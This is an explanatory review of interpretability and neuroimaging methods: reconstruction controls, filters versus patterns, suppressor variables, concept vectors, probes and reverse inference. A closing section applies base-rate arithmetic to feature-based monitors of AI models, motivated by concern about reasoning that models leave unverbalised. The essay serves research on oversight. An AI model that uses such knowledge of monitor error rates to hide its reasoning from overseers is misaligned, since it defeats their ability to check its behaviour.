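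Mayo and colleagues propose reporting two reference points alongside such scores. They compute the random baseline by replacing the scans with random numbers, retraining the compressed method and scoring its images. These images reflect what the method has learned about typical pictures, and they scored surprisingly well for both Brain-Diffuser and Takagi and Nishimoto's method. The researchers compute the reconstruction ceiling by giving the generator the test picture's true latent features, as a perfect translator would. The ceiling was fairly low for both methods, so even with perfect translation, the images would differ substantially from the test pictures.

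Shirakawa and colleagues call the second procedure a recovery check, and also judge its results by eye. Given the true features, the two text-guided methods produced pictures that were similar in meaning to the originals but looked different. The images from iCNN closely resembled the originals. In Brain-Diffuser, the features used for the rough first image were enough to recover the picture fairly well, but the images generated from CLIP features differed from it considerably. Poor scans therefore can't explain all the missing details in the final image.

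These checks matter even more for imagined pictures, because no one else can see what the person imagined. Zhang, Liang and Zhou (2026) review this research in *Seeing Without Seeing* and propose a null-signal control. The researcher first runs the trained method on the correct scan, and then on a scan from a different trial, keeping the generator and its random seed the same. The difference in average score is what Zhang and colleagues call neural dependence:

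Λ = E[score with the correct scan] − E[score with another scan]

The choice of the other scan determines what the control can detect. Suppose a method scores 80% on a test where chance is 50%. It scores 52% when given scans from trials with any other picture, and 77% when the other picture is from the same category. Λ is then 28 points in the first case and 3 in the second. The method uses brain activity, but almost entirely to identify the category. If the picture shows a brown dog on a red sofa, the 28 points might reflect only that it's a dog. Even a large difference within a category would not confirm every detail. Zhang and colleagues also note that they have not yet validated the measure on independent data.

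Some studies use a related control in which people choose between a reconstruction and an image that the same method generated from different brain activity. Both images benefit equally from the generator, so a method can't score well just by producing realistic pictures. On a benchmark of 12 seen pictures that Zhang and colleagues discuss, people chose Brain-Diffuser's correct reconstruction 80% of the time. Takagi and Nishimoto's method scored 49.6%, indistinguishable from chance. The generator's contribution therefore varies widely between methods that appear similar in design. Brain-Diffuser also scored 72% on the benchmark's simple shapes, so it extracted some information about them, although a forced choice shows only that one picture is a better match than the other.

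The true features of an imagined picture are unknown, so the recovery check has to use pictures that the same people have seen. Zhang and colleagues looked for their proposed controls in ten studies of mental imagery. One study fully reported a suitable null-signal control and five partially reported one. None reported a recovery check, though the check did not apply to six of the ten. Some of the studies were published before the concerns behind the controls became prominent.

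Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *NEURONS++* that a generator's prior may dominate a plausible output. They report that gradually changing the fMRI signal moves the generated content in a consistent direction, and that amplifying the signal from particular brain regions also changes the content. This is evidence that the output depends on the scan, but the picture can still contain many details that the signal did not determine.

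### Reconstructing shapes that were absent from training

These failures do not rule out faithful reconstruction from brain activity. *Visual Image Reconstruction from Brain Activity via Latent Representation* (Kamitani, Tanaka and Shirakawa, 2025) describes a 2008 experiment in which Miyawaki and colleagues showed people patterns on a grid of 10 × 10 patches. The training set contained 440 random patterns out of 2¹⁰⁰ possible ones. Miyawaki's team trained separate decoders to predict the contrast in small areas of the grid, each from a limited selection of voxels, and combined the predictions into an image. The reconstructions were recognisable for geometric shapes and letters that were not in the training set.

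This worked because a new shape is a new combination of familiar local patterns. The decoder for one corner of the grid can help reconstruct a letter it wasn't trained on, as long as its training included light and dark patches in that corner. The approach suits the early visual cortex, where neighbouring parts respond to neighbouring parts of the visual field.

*Deep image reconstruction from human brain activity* (Shen, Horikawa and colleagues, 2019) extended the idea to natural images with a method called iCNN. Decoders predict features at many layers of an image classifier, again from selected voxels, and an optimiser then searches for an image with those features. Although the training set contained only photographs, the method also reconstructed artificial shapes. According to figures compiled by Zhang and colleagues, people matched these reconstructions to the correct shape 91% of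 the time (chance was 50%).

The same approach had some success with imagined shapes, even without a generator trained on photographs. People identified the correct shape 80% to 86% of the time, depending on whose scans the images came from. Pixel correlation gave scores of only 50% to 54%, so the evidence depends on people recognising a resemblance that this measure does not capture. The approach did not reconstruct imagined natural images well.

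Cheng and colleagues applied a useful control to the same kind of pipeline in *Reconstructing visual illusory experiences from human brain activity* (2023). They wanted to reconstruct the lines and colours that people see in certain illusions but that are not in the picture. First they gave the generator the features of the picture itself, without any brain activity. The resulting images contained no illusory lines or colours, even when they added noise to the features. The generator is therefore an unlikely source of any such lines that appear when the features come from a brain scan.

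Kamitani co-authored the main critique, the review and both reconstruction methods defended here, so his laboratory's comparisons aren't entirely independent. But the conditions a method must meet are easy to check. The latent features must preserve the picture's appearance, which the recovery check tests. The translator must be able to combine those features in new ways, and the training pictures must vary enough for it to learn how. The test pictures must be new in the respects that the researcher claims to reconstruct. A method can meet these conditions for black-and-white patterns but not for photographs of crowded streets.

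### Generators that explain network units

Interpretability researchers use generators in much the same way. In 2016, Nguyen and colleagues introduced a method for explaining a unit in an image network with a trained generator, which turns a code c into an image G(c). The method searches for a code that makes the unit's activation, a(G(c)), large. Searching over codes instead of pixels restricts the result to images the generator can produce, which makes the pictures much more natural. Later methods use a diffusion model instead and steer its denoising steps toward images that activate the unit.

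Some problems with brain scans don't arise with a neural network, because the researcher can measure the unit's activation exactly and run the finished image through the network to confirm that it activates the unit. But this check confirms only that the image as a whole activates the unit. Suppose a unit responds to black and white stripes. A generator trained on photographs might produce a zebra standing in dry grass, because such stripes often appear in that setting. The image would activate the unit strongly and pass the check, even though the legs, ears and grass may contribute nothing to the activation.

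The generator's limits can also hide what a unit responds to. If the stimulus that activates the unit most is a pattern unlike any photograph, the search will return the best photograph-like substitute. A researcher can test for this with a recovery check, which takes a known image, such as plain stripes, and searches for the code that makes the generator reproduce it as closely as possible. If even the best code adds an animal, the absence of plain stripes from the explanation is only weak evidence about what the unit responds to.

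Even an accurate reconstruction can depend partly on the generator. When Shirakawa and colleagues inverted the image classifier VGG19, optimising the pixels directly gave reasonable results up to about the 11th of its 19 layers. With the same classifier, a weak prior that had not learned from natural images extended this to the 13th layer, and a generator trained on natural images extended it to the 15th. The additional recovery from deeper layers depended on the generator's ability to select a plausible photograph from the images that fit the layer's activations. This helps when the original was a photograph but may mislead when it was not.

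As a counterpart to the null-signal control, a researcher can generate images for several other units in the same layer, using the same generator, starting codes and number of attempts, and choose which images to show by a rule fixed in advance. If dry grass appears for most of the units, it probably comes from the generator. If it appears only for the stripe unit, the generator may still have added it because it learned that zebras and grass go together. To find out, the researcher can replace the grass with a plain background and measure the activation again, then do the same with the stripes.

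## What can be read from a decoder and its weights?

A reconstruction from a brain scan begins with a decoder. Even when the decoder is perfect, its weights can be misleading about where the information came from. If the decoder works on new scans, a voxel with a large weight seems to contain the information, and a voxel with a weight near zero seems irrelevant. Researchers who train decoders on the activations of neural networks often interpret the weights in the same way, and can make the same mistake.

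### Filters and patterns

Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013), in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, explain the problem with two measurement channels, such as two electrodes on the scalp. Channel 1 records a signal s together with noise d, which might come from the heartbeat. Channel 2 records only the noise:

x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

Suppose s and d are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. A linear decoder estimates the signal as ŝ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, which equals w₁s + (w₁ + w₂)d. Its average squared error is

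E[(ŝ − s)²] = (w₁ − 1)² + (w₁ + w₂)²

The error is zero only if the weights are (1, −1), so the best decoder subtracts channel 2 from channel 1. With channel 1 alone, the best weight is 1/2 and the error is 1/2. Although channel 2 contains no signal, including it reduces the error from 1/2 to zero, and its weight is as large in magnitude as channel 1's.

Haufe and colleagues call the weights a filter, because they extract the signal. The pattern describes how strongly the extracted signal shows up in each channel. To find it, they write the recordings as a forward model, x = Aŝ + ε, where ε is the part of the activity that is uncorrelated with the decoder's output. All variables have mean zero. Multiplying both sides by ŝᵀ and averaging gives

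E[xŝᵀ] = A E[ŝŝᵀ] + E[εŝᵀ]

The last term is zero by assumption, and E[ŝŝᵀ] is the covariance matrix of the output, Σŝ. Because ŝ = Wᵀx, the left side equals E[xxᵀ]W, or ΣxW, where Σx is the covariance matrix of the channels. Therefore ΣxW = AΣŝ, and

A = ΣxWΣŝ⁻¹

In the example, channel 1 has variance 2, channel 2 has variance 1, and their covariance is 1. Multiplying this covariance matrix by the filter gives (2 − 1, 1 − 1) = (1, 0). Dividing by the variance of the decoder's output, which is 1, gives the pattern (1, 0), which correctly places the signal in channel 1 only.

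A brain-computer interface needs a good filter, since only the accuracy of its output matters, but a surgeon who wants to avoid damaging a brain function needs the pattern. The filter could lead the surgeon to the wrong tissue, and the surgeon couldn't tell this from the signs and sizes of its weights. In one example, two classes differ in the average of channel 1 but not of channel 2, and the noise in the two channels is negatively correlated. The best linear classifier still gives channel 2 a positive weight twice as large as that of channel 1.

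Haufe and colleagues also simulated 100 datasets with 64 channels and a known signal location. The weights of ordinary logistic regression had a correlation of only 0.44 with the true pattern. Penalties that favour sparse or small weights raised this to 0.65 and 0.76, while the transformed weights reached at least 0.96. Sparsity does not solve the problem in general, because a decoder may need to use the noise channel to be accurate. In real EEG recordings, a single electrical source in the brain accounted almost perfectly for each of the five patterns they examined, with correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but accounted for the filters much less well, with correlations of 0.27 to 0.56.

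However, the pattern can mislead if the decoder is poor. If a decoder in the two-channel example used channel 1 alone, the transformation would give (1, 0.5), because the decoder's output would still contain the noise that channel 2 records. The pattern also can't separate brain processes that tend to occur together. If a researcher fits the decoder to a single target by ordinary least squares, the pattern is proportional to the covariance between each channel and the target, which can be computed without a decoder.

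### Suppressor variables and heat maps

Statisticians call channel 2 a suppressor variable. It is independent of the target but improves the prediction by helping to remove noise from another variable. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) gives a medical example. A disease might be related to blood pressure but not to age, while a patient's normal blood pressure depends on age. A model can predict the disease better by correcting the blood pressure reading for age, so it gives age some weight. A doctor who sees that weight may wrongly conclude that age is a risk factor.

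Heat maps can lead to the same mistake. Wilming, Budding and colleagues (2021), in *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables*, tested common methods on artificial images of 8 × 8 pixels. The signal that distinguished the two classes appeared in the upper left and lower left, while a distractor unrelated to the class appeared in the upper left and upper right. Correlated noise covered the whole image. A heat map that marked the upper right as important was therefore highlighting suppressors. The researchers trained linear classifiers on 100 such datasets at each of five signal strengths. They scored each heat map by how often a pixel related to the class received more importance than an unrelated one, with 0.5 as the chance level.

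When the signal was strongest, the classifiers were almost perfect, and linear patterns and three related methods approached a perfect score. LIME, which fits a simple model to the classifier's behaviour around one input, levelled off at about 0.6. So did permutation importance, which shuffles one input at a time and measures the loss of accuracy. SHAP, which divides the credit for a prediction among the inputs, scored in between. Some methods gave the distractor in the upper right more importance than the pure signal in the lower left.

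Two of the most successful methods, PatternNet and PatternAttribution, have a drawback that the score doesn't measure. Their heat maps for single images looked much like their averages over the whole dataset and barely resembled the images they were supposed to explain. Wilming and colleagues suggest that the overall statistics of the training data dominated these maps. This helped in a test where the same pixels mattered in every image, but could mislead when the relevant pixels differ between images.

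*Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) derives the reason for a simpler problem with two inputs. If the noise in the inputs has correlation c and standard deviations s₁ and s₂, the best classifier gives the suppressor a weight of −cs₁/s₂ times that of the informative input. Gradients, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all assign importance to the suppressor whenever c is not zero. So do counterfactual explanations, which look for the smallest input change that would alter the decision. Patterns and a few other methods give it exactly zero importance because they account for correlations in the data. But a version of SHAP that allows for correlated inputs still assigns importance to the suppressor, so using the data isn't sufficient.

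Whether it is an error to credit a suppressor depends on what the heat map is claimed to show. These studies count an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the target, because people often interpret heat maps that way. If the claim is about the function the model computes, a heat map that ignores the suppressor is wrong, because the output of a model with weights (1, −1) depends on the suppressor, its second input.

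Even this response depends on what changes. Raising x₂ by 1 while holding x₁ fixed lowers the output by 1, but if the source of the noise becomes stronger, both channels rise together and the output stays the same. Haufe and colleagues use a similar case to question what it means for a model to "use" a feature. For example, the weight alone doesn't show why a hiring model gives weight to an applicant's sex. Sex might predict the outcome in the training data, or the weight might remove the effect of sex from another variable, which would make the output less dependent on sex.

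A common test of a heat map is to remove the inputs it marks as important and check whether the model gets worse. In the two-channel example, setting channel 1 to zero raises the average squared error from 0 to 2, and setting channel 2 to zero raises it to 1. A heat map that gives the noise channel half the importance of the signal channel would therefore do well on this test.

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen, 2025) extends patterns to nonlinear models. Its method, PatternLocal, first fits a linear approximation to the model around one input. It then measures how each input variable covaries with the approximation's output among nearby training examples. The method uses this output instead of the correct label because using the label would explain the task rather than the model.

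One example used to illustrate PatternLocal has three inputs. The correct class depends on the product of two hidden signals, and the first two inputs each contain one signal mixed with noise. The third input contains only the noise. Gradients, LIME and SHAP gave the third input substantial importance, whereas PatternLocal gave it almost none. PatternLocal needs enough training examples near the case it explains, so it usually works with a simplified input, such as regions of an image instead of pixels.

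### Weights that belong to the network

The experimenter builds a brain decoder, so its success with x₁ − x₂ doesn't mean that any neuron performs that subtraction. But the incoming weights of a unit in an artificial network are part of the network's computation. If those weights are (1, −1), the unit subtracts its second input from its first. Replacing this filter with the pattern (1, 0) would hide the unit's use of the second input.

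A unit's filter describes what it computes, but its pattern also depends on the data, because it describes what accompanies the unit's activity in a given dataset. Suppose the network in the example receives new data in which the noise in the two channels comes from separate sources, each with variance 1. The channels now have zero covariance, so ΣxW is (2, −1) and the output has variance 3. The pattern changes from (1, 0) to (2/3, −1/3), although the network has not changed.

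Two projections of the same unit can therefore disagree without either being wrong. In the original data, the examples that activate the unit most have high values of s and values of d that average about zero, so their average lies along the pattern, (1, 0). An optimiser that maximises the unit's activation over inputs of a fixed size will return a multiple of the filter, (1, −1), whose negative second channel is not typical of the real examples.

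The filter is harder to use as an explanation for a unit deep in a network. Its weights apply to the previous layer's activations, so they describe the unit in terms of other units that also need explaining. Tracing the computation back to the pixels gives different effective weights for each input, because of the nonlinear functions in between.

### Concept vectors

Researchers often train their own decoders, called probes, on a network's activations to find out whether a property, such as verb tense, is present. Most probes are linear. Like the weights of a brain decoder, a probe's weights show how a researcher can extract the property. The network may not extract it that way, and some of the units with large weights may only help to cancel noise.

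For a probe, noise includes every other property that varies in the data. This matters when researchers use the weights as the direction of a concept, called a concept activation vector. For example, to find the vector for "band-aid" in a network that classifies skin lesions, they usually train a linear classifier to separate the activations of images with and without band-aids, then take its weights. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) proposes using the pattern instead. For a concept that is either present or absent, the pattern is the average activation with the concept minus the average without it.

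They compared both kinds of vector on images with artificial concepts, such as a timestamp added to photographs of skin lesions. Because they had each image with and without the concept, they could measure how the concept actually changed the activations. The pattern was closer to the direction of this change than the classifier's weights were, in all 13 convolutional layers of the image network VGG16 and for three datasets. The weights were better at detecting whether the concept was present, as one would expect of a filter.

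Using the wrong direction can reverse a conclusion about the model. One popular test multiplies the concept vector by the gradient of the model's output to measure how sensitive the output is to the concept. Pahde and colleagues built an example in which the model computes x₁ − x₂ and the concept changes both inputs equally, so the changes cancel and the correct sensitivity is zero. Using the pattern as the concept vector gave zero, but using the classifier's weights gave a value that depended on the direction of unrelated variation in the data.

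They also used the vectors to retrain networks to ignore the timestamp. In VGG16, retraining with the pattern cut the timestamp's share of the heat map's relevance from 62% to 26%. None of the four kinds of classifier weights they tried brought it below 54%. The benefit was much smaller in two other networks, where the share fell from 30% to 28% and from 55% to 52%.

Subtracting averages can capture other properties that correlate with the concept. If the photographs with band-aids tend to be brighter, the vector will include brightness. Pahde and colleagues leave separating correlated concepts to future work. For now, the safest comparison is between versions of the same image that differ only in the concept, but researchers can rarely obtain such pairs for natural photographs.

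### Sparse autoencoders and direction pairs

Filters and patterns can differ even without noise if a network's features overlap. Suppose one feature has the direction (1, 0) and another has the direction (0.6, 0.8). To measure the first feature without interference from the second, a linear decoder needs the filter (1, −0.75). The filter's dot product with (1, 0) is 1, and its dot product with (0.6, 0.8) is 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The filter puts a large weight on the second coordinate, which the first feature never changes.

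For each feature in a sparse autoencoder, the encoder's weights act as a filter and the matching column of the decoder matrix D acts as a pattern. If the feature values z are fixed and nothing else constrains D, regressing the activations on z gives the D with the lowest squared error. Haufe and colleagues show that the same regression gives their patterns when the decoder is linear.

A researcher needs the encoder to predict which activations will switch a feature on, and would naturally use the decoder direction to imitate the feature's presence. But the researcher trained both, and neither is part of the network as a neuron's weights are. An encoder can therefore accurately detect a property that the network itself never extracts.

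Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, try to narrow this gap by using the network's later layers when searching for directions. For each concept, they learn a decoding direction, which locates the concept in an image, and an encoding direction. Moving activations along the encoding direction shows how the prediction changes as the concept becomes stronger or weaker.

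The method learns the decoding directions by sorting the activations of image patches into clusters, so that each patch belongs to only a few clusters. It estimates the encoding directions with the covariance formula behind Haufe's patterns, but uses only patches that contain the concept, because concepts such as "car" and "tree" tend to exclude each other, which would distort an estimate based on all patches. A penalty also keeps each filter roughly perpendicular to the encoding directions of the other concepts, as in the example with (1, −0.75).

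The method also uses the later layers to adjust the directions. It shifts the activations to a point where every concept detector is undecided, and adjusts the directions to make the network's prediction there as uncertain as possible. The reasoning is that the prediction should be uncertain if the concepts it depends on are ambiguous.

In a synthetic test with three concepts and eight dimensions, the method identified every concept and recovered the encoding directions almost perfectly. The covariance formula was less reliable when applied to all patches, even with the true strength of each concept. The researchers generated the data from the model that the method assumes, so the test shows that the algorithm works when its assumptions hold. A real network might break the assumption about uncertainty, for instance by confidently choosing a default class when an image contains no familiar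 concept.

### The decoder's dictum

Researchers also draw conclusions from the mere fact that a decoder works. In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) describe a widely held principle, which they call the decoder's dictum, that being able to decode information from patterns of neural activity is strong evidence about what those patterns represent. They reject the dictum, arguing that decodability is a poor guide to what neural patterns represent. Information available to a decoder may go unused by the rest of the brain.

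A decoder can also succeed with a format that the system doesn't use. Suppose a circuit stores the numbers 0 to 7 as three binary digits, so that 5 is 1, 0, 1. A linear decoder with weights 4, 2 and 1 recovers every number exactly. This doesn't show that any part of the circuit represents the number as a single quantity, or that later parts combine the digits this way.

The test data also limit the conclusion. Kriegeskorte and Douglas point out that a decoder could use activity in the retina to distinguish one photograph of a cat from one photograph of a dog, simply because the images differ. To support a claim about cats and dogs in general, the decoder has to work on animals that were not in its training data. Even then, it might depend on the shape of the ears or eyes. Researchers can test this with artificial images that contain only some of these features.

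Encoding models have similar problems. If fur and animals usually appear together in the photographs, the fitted weights may not show which one accounts for a voxel's activity, and the penalty used in the fitting affects how the weight is divided between them. Kriegeskorte and Douglas also warn that the success of a single encoding or decoding model provides little support for a theory, since other models might predict the data equally well. They recommend testing many models against each other.

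Ritchie and colleagues suggest keeping decoding but improving the dictum by connecting the decoded activity to behaviour. For example, a classifier that separates animals from objects places each picture at some distance from its boundary. If the brain relies on the same information, people should be quicker to categorise pictures far from the boundary.

In 2018, Grootswagers, Cichy and Carlson used a classifier in this way to predict how people categorised objects. They could decode the category from activity throughout the visual parts of the brain, but only some of it predicted people's behaviour. The link was strongest towards the front of the ventral temporal cortex, a region on the underside of the brain involved in recognising objects. A link to behaviour is better evidence that the brain uses the information than decoding alone. However, an unusually clear picture could produce both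 a stronger response in a region and a faster decision, even if the response didn't affect the decision.

### What each model implies about causes

Weichwald and colleagues worked out in 2015 which causal conclusions encoding and decoding models allow. Their rules depend on whether the variable being encoded or decoded comes before or after the brain activity. An encoding model can support a causal claim when an experimenter assigns stimuli at random. If a channel's activity then varies with the stimulus, the stimulus affects that channel, directly or through other parts of the brain.

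A channel can help a decoder even if the stimulus has no effect on it, as channel 2 does in Haufe's example. Combining encoding and decoding models is more informative. A channel that doesn't vary with the stimulus but improves decoding provides context, as a suppressor does. If a channel varies with the stimulus but adds nothing to a decoder that has all the other channels, the stimulus affects it only indirectly. Both conclusions assume that the tests are accurate and that causal effects don't happen to cancel out.

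Responses, such as button presses, are different because the experimenter doesn't assign the brain activity at random. If a channel's activity varies with the response, it may have caused the response, or something else may have caused both. If the activity doesn't vary with the response, the channel is not a cause, again assuming that effects don't cancel out. A decoding model alone is inconclusive here too.

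Suppose a feature in a language model is more active for positive film reviews than for negative ones. Positive reviews may also be longer or mention different films, so the comparison doesn't show that sentiment affects the feature. To test this, a researcher could change the sentiment of randomly chosen reviews and keep everything else the same. Testing whether the feature affects the output requires a separate intervention on the feature itself.

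### Unused information in language models

In 2021, Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained language models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using data in which certain linguistic properties could not help with the task. Probes could still recover these properties from the activations. Much of this information came from the pretrained word vectors the models started with. In artificial tasks, models even encoded properties that varied at random, and probes recovered them well above chance.

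In the same year, Elazar and colleagues deleted information such as parts of speech from the activations of BERT, an early language model, and measured how much worse the model became at predicting words. A probe's accuracy at detecting a property did not correlate with how much the model depended on that property. High accuracy is therefore a poor reason to choose one property over another to explain the model's behaviour.

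The distinction between filters and patterns also matters when removing a property from a network's activations. Elazar and colleagues trained a linear probe for a property, deleted the direction of its weights from the activations, and repeated this with new probes until none could recover it. In the two-channel example, deleting the filter direction (1, −1) leaves both channels equal to s/2 + d, from which a new decoder can still account for 20% of the variance in the signal. A second round would remove everything left, including noise that other parts of a network might need. Deleting the pattern direction (1, 0) would remove the signal in one step and leave channel 2 intact.

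If performance drops after many deletions, the cause may therefore be damage to other information. Elazar and colleagues checked for this by deleting the same number of random directions and comparing the effects.

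## When a feature fires, how likely is it that its label applies?

People usually choose a label such as "fraud" by looking at inputs that activate a feature. When the feature later activates on a new email, they infer that the email involves fraud. This is a form of reverse inference, which neuroscientists have argued about for two decades.

### Broca's area and language

Brain imaging studies normally show that area Z becomes active when people engage a mental process X. Poldrack, in *Can cognitive processes be inferred from neuroimaging data?* (2006), described an "epidemic" of reasoning in the other direction. A researcher finds activity in area Z during a new task and concludes that the task engages X, because earlier studies found activity there when people engaged X. For example, researchers in one study found more activity in the striatum, which responds to reward, when rats suckled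 their pups than when they received cocaine, and concluded that suckling is more rewarding.

This argument has the form "if process X is engaged, area Z is active; Z is active; therefore X is engaged", which is invalid because other processes may also activate Z. Poldrack still regards the activity as evidence for X, and uses Bayes' rule to calculate how much it adds. The result depends on the prior probability that the task engages X, and on selectivity, which is how much more often the area is active with X than without it. Shirakawa and colleagues later applied Bayes' rule to realistic reconstructions.

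To estimate how selective Broca's area is for language, Poldrack used BrainMap, a database that then held 3,222 experimental comparisons. Of the 869 comparisons from language studies, 166 (19%) showed activity in a 20 mm cube within the area, compared with 199 of the other 2,353 (8.5%). Activity there was therefore about 2.3 times as likely in a language comparison as in any other. This ratio is the Bayes factor, the number by which the evidence multiplies the prior odds. If the prior probability of language processing is 0.5, activity in the cube raises it to 0.69. By a common convention, a Bayes factor below 3 is weak evidence, and one above 10 is strong.

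Even the prior of 0.5 is too high. Only 27% of the comparisons in the database came from language studies. Of the 365 comparisons that reported activity in the cube, 166 (45%) came from language studies, so guessing "language" whenever the cube was active would have been wrong more than half the time. Researchers also tend to use reverse inference for processes that their task does not directly manipulate, which lowers the prior further. With a prior of 10%, the same evidence raises the probability to only 20%.

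Smaller regions were more selective, with a Bayes factor of 4.5 for a 4 mm cube and 1.7 for a 40 mm cube. For comparison, one standard definition of Broca's area has about the volume of a 28 mm cube. Poldrack also warns that databases use coarse categories, so they provide little support for conclusions about specific processes.

### Known tasks and larger databases

Machery proposed in 2014 to drop the prior and compare only likelihoods, as Calzavarini and Cevolani recount in *Abductive Reasoning in Cognitive Neuroscience*. The researcher then asks which of two hypotheses makes the observed activity more likely, without having to guess a prior. With Poldrack's counts, the activity favours language by 2.3 to 1. But this only shows which hypothesis the activity supports, and that hypothesis may still be improbable.

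Hutzler's defence, from the same year, makes every probability conditional on the task. If people in an experiment either read words or look at faces, it doesn't matter that a region also responds to music. Knowing the task can also make the prior much higher. Weiskopf's *Data Mining the Brain to Decode the Mind* describes a 2013 experiment in which Wager and colleagues applied heat to people's skin and trained a classifier to tell painful from merely warm stimuli. It correctly classified 93% of the painful stimuli and 93% of the warm ones. If half the stimuli are painful, a positive result means a 93% chance of pain. If the classifier were used on a group in which 1% of people were in pain, with the same error rates, a positive result would mean a 12% chance. The error rates would probably be higher too, because these people would be in many states that the experiment did not include.

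Another response was to collect much more data. The online platform NeuroSynth extracts locations of brain activity from more than 14,000 papers, along with the words those papers use often. It can estimate how likely a mental process is, given activity at some location. In 2015, Lieberman and Eisenberger used it to argue that the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region with many proposed functions, is selective for pain. Yarkoni, who created NeuroSynth, objected that they had compared pain mainly with just three other groups of terms, so pain might only be the best of a few poor candidates. They had also ranked the terms by a statistic that measures confidence that an association exists, rather than its strength.

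Base rates were a further problem. Pain appears in about 3.5% of the studies and memory in 16%, but NeuroSynth gives every term a prior of 0.5 by default. If activity in a brain region had a Bayes factor of 5 for each term, NeuroSynth would give both a probability of 83%. With the actual frequencies as priors, the probabilities would be 15% for pain and 49% for memory. Even those frequencies reflect what neuroscientists choose to study, which may differ from how often people are in pain or remembering something.

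More recent decoders use whole patterns of activity instead of single regions. Earlier classifiers typically distinguished only a few tasks, and *Decoding brain activity using a large-scale probabilistic functional-anatomical atlas of human cognition* notes that there was little evidence they would work with new laboratories, designs or people. Menuet, Meudec and colleagues (2022), in *Comprehensive decoding mental processes from Web repositories of functional brain images*, trained a decoder on tens of thousands of brain maps and tested it on studies not used in training. The decoder did better than chance for 92% of the 51 concepts tested. This improves on inferring a mental process from activity in Broca's area, because the decoder had to distinguish each process from many alternatives.

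But Menuet and colleagues also found that the decoder recognised face tasks mostly from the activity that accompanied people's right-hand responses. It also confused perceiving emotions with perceiving faces, because experimenters usually test emotion perception by showing faces. Weiskopf argues that such problems are general, because a classifier can succeed by using differences unrelated to the mental process of interest, such as the movements each task requires. Accuracy also trades off against stability. In one study, the settings that gave the best predictions produced weights that changed almost completely when researchers retrained the classifier.

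Weiskopf distinguishes two purposes of reverse inference that people often confuse. Predictive reverse inference needs only a reliable sign of the process, just as a doctor can use a blood marker that does not cause the disease. Functional reverse inference also requires that the activity indicate the process because it carries it out. The right-hand signal might be good enough for prediction as long as future studies use the same kind of response, but it would not explain how the brain recognises faces.

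### The arithmetic of a feature label

Monitoring is a practical reason to care how well a feature predicts the concept in its label. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that monitoring models' internal activations is more urgent because of Anthropic's concern about reasoning that models do not put into words. In a simple monitor, a feature "fires" when its activation passes a threshold, and someone then checks the input or stops the model. Using the monitor well requires knowing how likely it is that the concept is present when the feature fires. Top-activating examples show this only for the strongest activations.

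Suppose a concept is present in 1% of inputs. A feature fires on 90% of the inputs with the concept and 5% of the rest. Among 10,000 inputs, the counts are:

| | Feature fires | Feature does not fire | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept present | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Concept absent | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |

The concept is present in 90 of the 585 cases where the feature fires, or 15%. The Bayes factor of 18 is strong evidence by the convention above, but the prior odds are only 1 to 99. If the 20 highest activations all come from the 90 correct cases, a researcher who looks only at those 20 will find that the label fits every one.

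A balanced test set also hides the problem. With 100 inputs that contain the concept and 100 that do not, the same feature would fire on 90 of the first group and 5 of the second, so the label would apply to 95% of the firings. When the concept is common in actual use, the inference can be quite good, which is Hutzler's point. If 30% of the messages to a customer service system are refund requests, a refund feature with the same error rates would be right 89% of the times it fired.

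Comparing likelihoods, as Machery suggests, can help to choose between labels, but finding the probability that a label applies also requires the base rate. Suppose a feature fires on 90% of fraudulent emails and 30% of ordinary emails about banking. The likelihoods favour fraud by 3 to 1. But if ordinary banking emails are 100 times as common as fraudulent emails, only about 3% of the feature's firings on these two kinds of email are on fraudulent ones.

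A feature's error rate also depends on whether errors are counted per token or per document. Suppose a feature fires wrongly on one token in 10,000. If the errors were independent, it would fire wrongly at least once in about 10% of 1,000-token documents that don't contain the concept. In practice, errors probably cluster in certain documents, which would lower this percentage but cause repeated errors in those documents.

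### Making labels from examples

Top-activating examples depend on the data the researcher searches. A typical page on Neuronpedia, a website that displays information about features, uses 24,576 prompts of 128 tokens each, or about three million tokens, from a collection of web text. If a feature responds most strongly to something that occurs once in ten million tokens, those prompts will probably not contain it, and the top examples will show inputs that activate the feature less strongly.

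In 2021, Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that judging a neuron by the sentences that activate it most strongly can create an illusion of meaning. They searched for these sentences in different text collections, using neurons in BERT. A neuron's top sentences in one collection could suggest a single, simple concept, while those in another suggested a different one. The same happened with combinations of neurons. This was partly because each collection covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. For example, a hypothetical neuron that responds to numbers followed by units might look like a cooking neuron in a collection of recipes and a medicine neuron in a collection of prescriptions.

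Two years later, OpenAI automated the labelling. GPT-4 read text excerpts alongside the activations of a neuron in the older model GPT-2 XL and wrote a description of the neuron. It then simulated the neuron by using only the description to predict its activation at each token of other excerpts. The score measured how closely the simulated activations matched the real ones. Cammarata, who started the project, said that about 1.7% of neurons were interpretable by its most generous measure. In the same year, Anthropic (2023) called the neuron an unnatural unit for human understanding because so many neurons are polysemantic.

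Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's descriptions more strictly in 2023 by treating each one as a claim that the neuron fires on all texts that fit the description and on no others. Even the descriptions with the highest confidence had high error rates. A simulation score can be high despite these errors, since a close match on a few large activations can outweigh many errors on small ones.

In a detection test, which is simpler, a judge (usually another language model) reads the description and predicts whether the feature will fire on each of a set of passages. Researchers can then separate precision, the share of firings in which the concept is present, from recall, the share of inputs with the concept on which the feature fires. (Some papers treat the label as the prediction and the firing as the outcome, which swaps the two names.) In the example above, precision is 15% and recall is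 90%.

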